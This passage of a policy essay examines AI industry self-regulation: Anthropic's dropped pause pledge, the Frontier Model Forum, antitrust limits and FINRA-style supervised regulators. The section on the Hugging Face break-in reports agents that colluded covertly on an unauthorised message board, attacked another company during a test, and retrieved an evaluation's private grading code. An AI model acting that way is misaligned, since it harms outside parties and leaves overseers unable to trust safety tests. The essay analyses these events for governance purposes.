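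Thomas blames the structure of the industry, arguing that competition left Anthropic no choice but to abandon its commitment. Defenders can add that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the company was honest about a promise it could not keep, when it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the later safeguards so weakly that it was certain to meet them.

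Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and remaining competitive, so "no choice" is too strong. The company itself wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments Anthropic made to governments in 2024, which had no exception for cases where rivals were careless.

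Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's graders, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

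In November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement saying that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

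The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. One of them, Max Tegmark, is president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had given Anthropic the highest grade four months earlier. That grade was only a C+, so the two judgements are compatible. A legislator deciding whether the industry needs a regulator would care more about the grade than about Anthropic's rank, which is more useful to a buyer comparing developers.

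### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the agents cooperating covertly inside a supposedly secure environment. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

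The incident exposed a gap in the companies' promises. The 2023 pledge required testing before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, so the break-in could have happened even if OpenAI had fully kept its pledge. The risk was foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute, working from evidence gathered before the break-in, had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely.

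The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI ignored security warnings from its staff. If the report is accurate, the company had the information it needed and failed to act on it. This weakens the argument that the industry should regulate itself because its staff know the technology best. Their knowledge helps only if someone with the power to slow the work listens to them, and the executives who had that power reportedly wanted faster testing.

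The agents also damaged the evidence that a safety framework depends on. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code. A model that can do this might pass a safety test without being safe, so the company needs to protect the test from the model as well as protect the public.

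### When companies held back

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

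No law required these pauses, and idle computers are expensive, so the pauses are good evidence that a company will stop when its own models alarm it. But both followed a failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The second incident came about a month after the company announced the first pause, so whatever it fixed in August was not enough.

Thomas reports that OpenAI cut the time for safety tests before deployment, apparently in response to competition. Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum length for testing, so a company can shorten its tests without breaking either. Shorter tests may be adequate if the tools have improved, but the public cannot judge that without knowing what the testers left out.

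In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. That month's export controls forced the company to suspend Fable 5 within days, so officials evidently thought the safeguards insufficient. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, but at the government's request. Such delays are evidence of government pressure and should not count as self-restraint.

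The largest voluntary delay came on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. Amodei described the decision as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

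The same announcement covered two other delays, which some news reports conflated with the first. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. This internal restriction is particularly relevant because the models in the summer's incidents had escaped from companies' internal tests.

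Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Its defenders can fairly say that it was still willing to pause without the promise, and in April it had clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it thought this appropriate. Investors did not punish the pause, since the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. But outsiders cannot rely on this freedom to pause, because Anthropic would also have complied with its policy if it had trained the model on schedule.

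Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful leading company can start a "race to the top" by making good practices attractive to recruits and customers. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports this, but four leading developers have retreated from pause commitments, which suggests that the approach works better for practices that require little sacrifice. Amodei's own proposals also suggest this. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will voluntarily try a wait of 14 days.

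### What each kind of failure would take to fix

Clear breaches are rare in this record, partly because few promises are specific enough to break. Besides Z.ai's missing framework, some of the best-documented cases are ones Anthropic reported itself. In 2024 it said that it had finished one round of tests late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin its policy required. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policy more flexible. A penalty would deter serious breaches, but if it applied only to companies that wrote precise rules and admitted breaking them, other companies would write vaguer rules.

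Anthropic followed its own procedure when it rewrote the policy in February, so penalties would not have prevented the change. The board approves revisions after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some revisions strengthened oversight, including one that let the trust request outside reviews, so a ban on changes would be a mistake. A notice period would at least let employees and officials object before a company weakened a safeguard, but someone outside the company would need the power to refuse the change in order to stop it.

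Vague promises need to be written more precisely. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also recommend that companies publish what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. The calls for a pause that several AI companies made in 2026 would not meet these standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies supported a pause only if developers in several countries stopped together, and did not say what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

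Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a more testable promise. The company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. In October 2026 it announced that it had succeeded, after comparing its automated system with the results of reward schemes run between April and September. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it had described the roadmap's targets as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

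## What can the AI industry's own bodies do without government backing?

Anthropic set its own target for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, then judged that it had met it. An industry body could set one test for several developers and have someone else grade the results. AI companies have founded three bodies that do some of this work, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a fourth with wider aims. None has legal powers. Each depends on what its members will accept, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

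### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after making their first promises at the White House. Zakrzewski and Tiku noted in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* that the companies were moving faster than policymakers, who were still debating whether Washington needed an AI regulator. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a member-funded, non-profit trade association, and only companies that develop frontier models can join.

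The Forum also funds outside research through its AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. Its grants support work such as developing tests for dangerous capabilities. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the fund at more than $10 million. That can pay for useful studies, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of building a single frontier model.

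The Forum also publishes guidance on what a safety framework should contain, how to test models for biological and cyber dangers, and how outside assessors should work. Its members scored well on the 2023 commitments, but they can ignore the guidance without penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belonged to the Forum when they weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

The Forum's most practical achievement is probably an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. For example, if Microsoft's staff discover a way of phrasing questions that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, they can warn the other members. The same phrasing often works on other companies' models, and members who have been warned can block it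 before it spreads.

Each company gains from receiving such warnings and loses little by giving them, so this cooperation should last without penalties. It works less well for embarrassing information. A developer whose model had escaped from a test environment might prefer to keep quiet, and the Forum has no inspectors who could find out. If the Forum did catch a member hiding something, the most it could do is presumably expel the company. The company would lose the warnings and some of its reputation, but it could keep training and selling models.

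### The Partnership on AI and MLCommons

The Partnership on AI is older and much broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it now includes universities, news organisations and campaign groups as well as companies. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models safely and separate guidance on AI-generated images, audio and video. Supporters of the guidance on AI-generated media agree to describe publicly how they have applied it. The Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

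Critics who join the Partnership on AI have not gained much power over its member companies. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 because it saw no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. One resignation does not prove that the Partnership had no influence, but as a member, Access Now could see how the companies behaved. The Partnership can publish advice and embarrass a company a little, but it can't make the company follow the advice.

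MLCommons began as a group of engineers and companies that compared the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety test that gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. It gives the chatbot one of five grades, from poor to excellent, largely by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a set of reference models.

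Such a grade is easier to use than a long safety report. A bank choosing a chatbot could require "good" or better in its contract. But developers do not have to submit their models, and one that expects a bad grade has little reason to. The original test also examines answers to single prompts, so a buyer would learn almost nothing from an excellent grade about whether a model acting as an agent might break out of a test environment.

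### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal regardless of the reason for them. They judge most others case by case, asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. The government can bring a case, and customers who have lost money can sue for three times their losses.

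Sharing warnings carries the least risk. A developer that tells its rivals about a new jailbreak leaves each of them free to decide what to build, what to charge and when to release it. Sharing testing methods is similarly safe. Sharing test results for an unreleased model is riskier, because a rival can learn from them how good the model is and roughly when it will go on sale. An outside organisation could reduce this risk by collecting the results and passing on only the safety findings.

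A common standard is riskier because it can shut out competitors. In the 1980s, manufacturers of steel electrical pipe packed a standards meeting with recruits who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct, and let a verdict against the largest of these manufacturers stand. If three big AI developers wrote a standard that only a company with a huge testing department could meet, a smaller developer might bring a similar claim.

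Antitrust law also limits how an industry can punish companies. In the 1930s American dress designers formed a guild to stop manufacturers from copying their work. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and the guild fined members who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal in 1941, although the guild argued that it was only preventing wrongdoing. Courts have since given associations more room to expel members. But the large cloud-computing companies would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to cut off a developer that had failed a safety test.

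Agreeing to delay releases, or to limit the computing power used for training, is the kind of cooperation that carries the most antitrust risk, because it directly restricts what customers can buy. A safety motive may not be a defence. An engineers' society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. Government approval does not necessarily protect companies either. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme, but the court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity.

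Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google already face an antitrust suit accusing them of coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Nine days before that report, on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Similar public statements by several executives are not in themselves an illegal agreement, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies coordinated.

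A company can still legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and a rival that notices may independently do the same. If each company would prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did (a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma), trustworthy information about rivals might achieve much of what an agreement would.

### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

Some AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would remove the legal risk of slowing development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity, because they were asking for both more safety regulation and permission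 to agree on limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The two requests are more consistent than Ferguson suggests, since a common rule would ease the pressure to race whether Congress or the companies wrote it. The public has more reason to care who writes it than the companies do, because companies with a broad exemption could describe an ordinary cartel as a safety measure.

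A narrower bill, already before Congress, would exempt AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, backed it in July 2026. Congress gave a similar exemption in 2015 to companies that shared warnings about cyberattacks. Such a law might reassure cautious lawyers, but it would mostly protect cooperation that already carried fairly little legal risk.

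Others see less need for new law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several contributors weigh whether existing law is enough or federal agencies should issue clearer guidance.

Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer reassures them about the government but does not stop a private lawsuit like the one in September. A standards organisation can also notify the government of its work under a 2004 law. Courts must then judge that work case by case, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the organisation. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part. The organisation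 must also be open and balanced, with fair procedures and a right of appeal, so a body controlled by three developers might not qualify.

### The case for relying on industry bodies anyway

In *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, makes the fullest legal argument for self-regulation. Gavoor expects industry bodies to become one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, because Congress is slow and divided, presidents reverse one another's policies, and the states are passing conflicting laws. The Supreme Court has also made federal agencies easier to challenge. In 2024, for example, it ended the rule that judges should generally defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

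Gavoor argues that a credible industry body would write an enforceable rulebook, audit its members and impose real penalties. Even without legal powers, it could withdraw a company's membership or certificate, or make it harder for the company to reach customers. Gavoor treats antitrust law as the central limit on such a body and proposes safeguards to address it. Transparent procedures make it harder for large members to rig a standard against small ones. A fair hearing helps the body defend an expulsion in court, and strict limits on what members share keep prices and release plans out of their meetings.

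Gavoor proposes that the government strengthen such a body by linking its purchases to the body's benchmarks. A federal agency could announce that it would buy AI models only from developers with a valid safety certificate. Developers that wanted the contract would then have a financial reason to get the certificate and keep it. The method has a precedent in cloud computing, where companies generally need a security authorisation before federal agencies will use their services, and accredited outside firms do much of the assessment.

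A federal purchasing requirement is a better answer to the antitrust problem than a broad exemption, since a customer that insists on a safe product isn't conspiring with anyone. Banks and hospitals might also copy the requirement. But a developer could avoid it by giving up federal contracts, or could keep its certificate for the models it sells while running a more dangerous one internally. If the leading developers wrote the benchmark, the government's purchases could also give them an advantage over smaller rivals. And an industry body that relies on federal purchasing has some government backing, which officials can withdraw.

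Companies also join such bodies out of self-interest. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, quotes Gavoor's observation that firms govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". The magazine approves, and recommends the article to technology executives as something close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The prospect of avoiding regulation may well persuade executives to found an industry body, but it gives them less reason to keep paying for a strict one after the threat of legislation has passed.

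### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal Hassabis made on 14 July 2026 for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis modelled the proposal on FINRA. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the reviews would start as voluntary and might later become a condition for selling a model.

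At first the administration seemed interested. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the new body, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic formed a working group in July and met regularly. But the industry was divided, and Gold (2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. According to Sina, a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer.

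The three companies continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed the talks in mid-September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

Stan writes that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification might be the most useful of these, because the September accord requires six companies to hire an auditor by 31 December but nobody decides which auditors are competent. The Authority will probably start too late to help them choose their first auditors, and a company that has already hired an uncertified auditor may not want to change.

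Nobody has explained what would happen to a member that failed a test or hid an incident. The Authority could create penalties without a new law by writing them into its membership contract, as the video-game ratings board does with fines. Each member might, for example, deposit a large sum and lose some of it after a serious breach. Deterring a company racing to release a leading model might require a penalty of billions of dollars, which the members themselves would have to approve.

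The choice of chief executive will also matter. Sina reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. He knows both the industry and the administration. But The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* describes him as raising money to invest in later-stage companies, with a focus on AI. He could not credibly run the fund and the Authority at once, because the Authority's decisions could change the value of the fund's investments.

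### Objections to an unsupervised body

Several well-known critics doubt that any such body could be enough. Stan notes that Bill Gates said so in September, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the AI laboratories at a conference in Amsterdam. Tom Wheeler, who led the lobby groups for American cable and wireless companies before chairing the Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* the need to make AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest. Laboratories that write their own standards cannot guarantee this, because they can leave out any harm that costs them nothing.

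Smaller competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who writes them. His company would benefit from lighter rules, just as the leaders might benefit from heavier ones. The Authority could easily answer him by giving smaller developers, and people outside the industry, a vote on its standards. Brookings has argued for adding governments and civil society to the companies' standards work.

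IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who would choose the watchdogs. If the companies appoint the Authority's board and the board certifies the auditors, the companies indirectly control the auditors. Even an independent body would see only what the companies let it see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that developers now decide whether outsiders may examine each release, and usually make them sign non-disclosure agreements. The Council also expects allied governments to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry funds.

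The companies have partial replies. Hassabis argues that the industry must provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and staff who could earn a lot elsewhere. American utilities also pay for INPO's strict inspections of nuclear plants, so industry funding need not make an inspector weak. The Authority could deal with the access problem too if its founders signed contracts requiring them to open their models to its testers, but they have not yet publicly committed to doing so.

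The three chief executives' main reply is that they wanted more than a purely private body. Hassabis proposed federal oversight from the start. Axios reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from its first day, and that Altman favoured an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. The critics and the chief executives agree that a purely private body is second best. The companies' position is reasonable as long as they keep supporting stronger oversight. That support would be easier to believe if they designed the Authority so that a government agency could later take over its supervision.

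### The Authority and the six tasks

The table compares the three existing bodies with what the companies reportedly plan for the Authority.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | MLCommons | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting rules** | Guidance | Guidance | A graded test | Standards for testing and incident reports |
| **Getting information** | Warnings that members choose to share | Supporters' own accounts; public incident database | Chatbots' answers to its prompts | Incident reports from members |
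| **Checking compliance** | No inspections | No inspections | Grades the answers itself | Auditors that it certifies |
| **Penalising breaches** | Expulsion at most | Expulsion at most | A bad grade, or none | Undefined |
| **Binding unwilling firms** | No | No | No | No |
| **Answering to the public** | Publishes guidance, but not members' warnings | Includes civil society, without control over companies | Publishes methods and grades | Undefined |

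As proposed, the Authority would do considerably more than the Forum, especially in checking compliance. A common incident report could be valuable even without penalties. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported the first break-in by their models that summer to a shared body in the same format, other developers might have checked their own test environments sooner.

The Authority's clearest weakness is that it could not bind unwilling companies. Only three of the six companies that signed the September accord are known to be planning the Authority, and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed an earlier version. It could not compel Meta or xAI to join, and antitrust law would make it risky for members to punish them for staying out. It also could not do anything about a Chinese developer that released a dangerous open-weight model. The three founders might keep to a testing standard that delayed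 them by a few weeks, since customers may pay for certified models, but they would be much less likely to keep to one that let a non-member overtake them.

The founders do control how open the Authority is. They could publish draft standards, invite objections, and release auditors' findings without security-sensitive details. Smaller developers could then see whether the standards were unfair to them. Antitrust law would not prevent any of these steps.

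## How would a self-regulatory body under government supervision work?

The planned Standards Authority will have no power over developers that don't join. Congress could change that by requiring every frontier developer to join such a body and having a government agency oversee it, which would make it a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO). Most American proposals for a supervised SRO are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

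### How FINRA works

In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the new SEC holding powers in reserve. In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. Those brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

A brokerage that deals with the public has to join FINRA and, as Thomas points out, can't choose between bodies with different rules the way a company can choose between stock exchanges. Members' fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Fines could give FINRA a motive to punish firms for the money, so it keeps the fines out of its operating budget and restricts how it can spend them, according to a board report by FINRA (2026).

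*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) explains that firms voting for industry seats can choose only among candidates in their own size category, so the biggest brokers cannot pick the small brokers' representative. An industry executive can still chair the board despite the public majority. InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* reports that Curtis, an executive at the brokerage Raymond James, was re-elected as chair.

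When FINRA wants to change a rule substantially, it sends the text to the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. This often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA changed its fees this way in April 2026, and the SEC (2026) issued its notice two weeks after the change took effect. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

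FINRA's staff inspect member firms and investigate suspected breaches. Penalties include fines, repayments to customers, suspension and a permanent ban. A firm that loses its case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A ban from FINRA is a much heavier penalty than expulsion from a trade association, because a banned broker cannot carry on as a non-member.

### FINRA's record

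In 1994, prices on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD then owned, could move in steps of an eighth of a dollar. That year two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for many leading shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. By keeping to even eighths, the dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

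NASD was supposed to police these dealers. In 1996, the SEC found that NASD had not adequately enforced some of its rules or investigated violations of them, and that the dealers had undue influence over it. The SEC's order contained 14 requirements, including substantial public representation on NASD's board and an independent internal audit, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

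The Bernard Madoff case exposed a different weakness, the limits of a self-regulatory body's powers. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage and also managed clients' money. For many years he paid existing clients with money from new ones, until the fraud collapsed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly inspected the brokerage, but their powers did not extend to investment advice, where the fraud was. The SEC had power over that business and had received detailed warnings, but it also missed the fraud. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. An AI regulator with power only over released models could similarly miss a dangerous model that a company runs internally.

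FINRA's everyday enforcement also has critics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, which was then the largest fine it had imposed. A fine of that size would not deter an AI developer that stood to earn billions from releasing a model early. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA had applied the label to no firms in the label's first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

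Thomas replies that the SEC has compared the model with alternatives and consistently concluded that the benefits of expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC is well informed, but it has an interest in keeping the model, because without FINRA it would have to inspect thousands of brokers itself.

FINRA now wants to undo part of the 1996 reform. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. Public governors would hold between 41.7 and 47.4 per cent of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. FINRA argues that it no longer owns Nasdaq, that professional staff decide whom to punish, and that more industry expertise would help the board. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. In late November, Bureaucracy Times reported that the request was still before the SEC.

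Supporters of a "FINRA for AI" usually offer a public majority on its board as the main protection against capture. If that majority depends on a regulator's order, a later regulator can remove it. Congress could write the majority into law, so that neither the private body nor its supervisor could change it alone.

### The proposals for AI

Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026 and revised the design in July. Google published its version, a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), in June, and Hassabis published his own in July. Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a proposal that the administration later shelved. The fullest account of it is in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*.

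| | Thomas, July | Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) | Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | Bessent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, plus others the supervisor names | Developers of frontier models, with 10²⁶ operations as a temporary test | Developers whose models reach set scores on benchmarks | Undisclosed |
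| **Supervisor** | A new agency within the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government | SEC |
| **Board** | Independent majority of two or three seats | Independent and industry directors, in no stated ratio | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undisclosed |
| **Rules** | Private body drafts, supervisor approves and can step in | Private body sets standards under federal oversight | Private body writes tests and updates them, perhaps quarterly | AI and finance companies help set standards |
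| **Enforcement** | Inspections, penalties and appeals | Annual audits and a signed statement before release | Voluntary review, later a compulsory test | Undisclosed |
| **Funding** | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| **Foreign and open-weight models** | Covered, under separate rules | Mutual recognition between countries | Covered if they reach the frontier | Undisclosed |

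Training operations are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of danger. A developer that reached the frontier with less computing power would escape the rules until somebody designated it. Google wants to replace the count with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three published designs would eventually measure capability, but they differ on who would set the threshold. Hassabis would leave it to the private body, while Thomas would leave it to the government supervisor because the body's existing members could set it to their own advantage.

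In April Thomas proposed giving each member company a seat on the board, but by July he preferred elections among the members, which would make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly hurt its rivals. A new independent governor would need the support of separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. This process should produce governors whom the companies respect, but it also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be tough.

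A private body can write rules quickly, but it may have little reason to. Thomas expects that, without pressure, it would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and let the supervisor write the rule if the body's response was inadequate. The federal energy regulator can make such demands of the body that writes grid standards, but it cannot write the standards itself.

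The proposals differ most on enforcement. Thomas wants inspectors to follow a model from the choice of training data to its use after release, and would require models for internal use to pass safety tests too. Google would start with "procedural" audits of whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The auditors would review predefined sets of documents and let the company respond to their findings before finishing a confidential report to the FARO. Audits of the models themselves would come later. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), a blog post about the plan, calls the audits voluntary. Google's first stage therefore resembles the certification of chemical companies, which had no detectable effect on their emissions or accidents.

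Hassabis puts more weight on testing models directly. Developers would submit them up to 30 days before release, and the reviews would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body would keep some tests secret from developers, and could coordinate a slowdown among them if the danger became serious enough. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would run a high antitrust risk, so this power would probably need a basis in law. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but told Kahn's magazine, Fortune, that there had to be a precise plan for making them compulsory.

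Thomas also replaced fees on AI developers with a levy on the companies that supply computing power. These suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, which would make the body less dependent on any one developer. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop AI, so some of the companies the body inspects would still be among its main funders. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy to keep the body from being underfunded or growing unchecked.

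Under Thomas's design, foreign companies would have to follow the rules without voting on them. American cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the body had certified it. The supervisor would oversee open-weight models, keeping a register of approved ones and testing them at public expense. A business using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. These rules could cover most business use, but Thomas admits that they would not stop a determined individual. Kahn points out that they also would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

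The Bessent proposal was partly meant to help Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking. Bloomberg's reporters could not find out what tests it required, how the regulator would be funded or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but Thomas doubts that it has the technical staff or the security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a weapon.

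An existing SRO may test part of the idea sooner. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the SEC supervises, has proposed AI safety standards that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards need the SEC's approval but no new law. But companies can list elsewhere, so the standards could not bind an unwilling developer.

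### One model, from test to appeal

Suppose Congress has adopted Thomas's July design, and a developer has trained a model that scores above the body's threshold on a test of biological knowledge. The developer must then submit the model to further tests before using or releasing it, although the score does not prove the model is dangerous.

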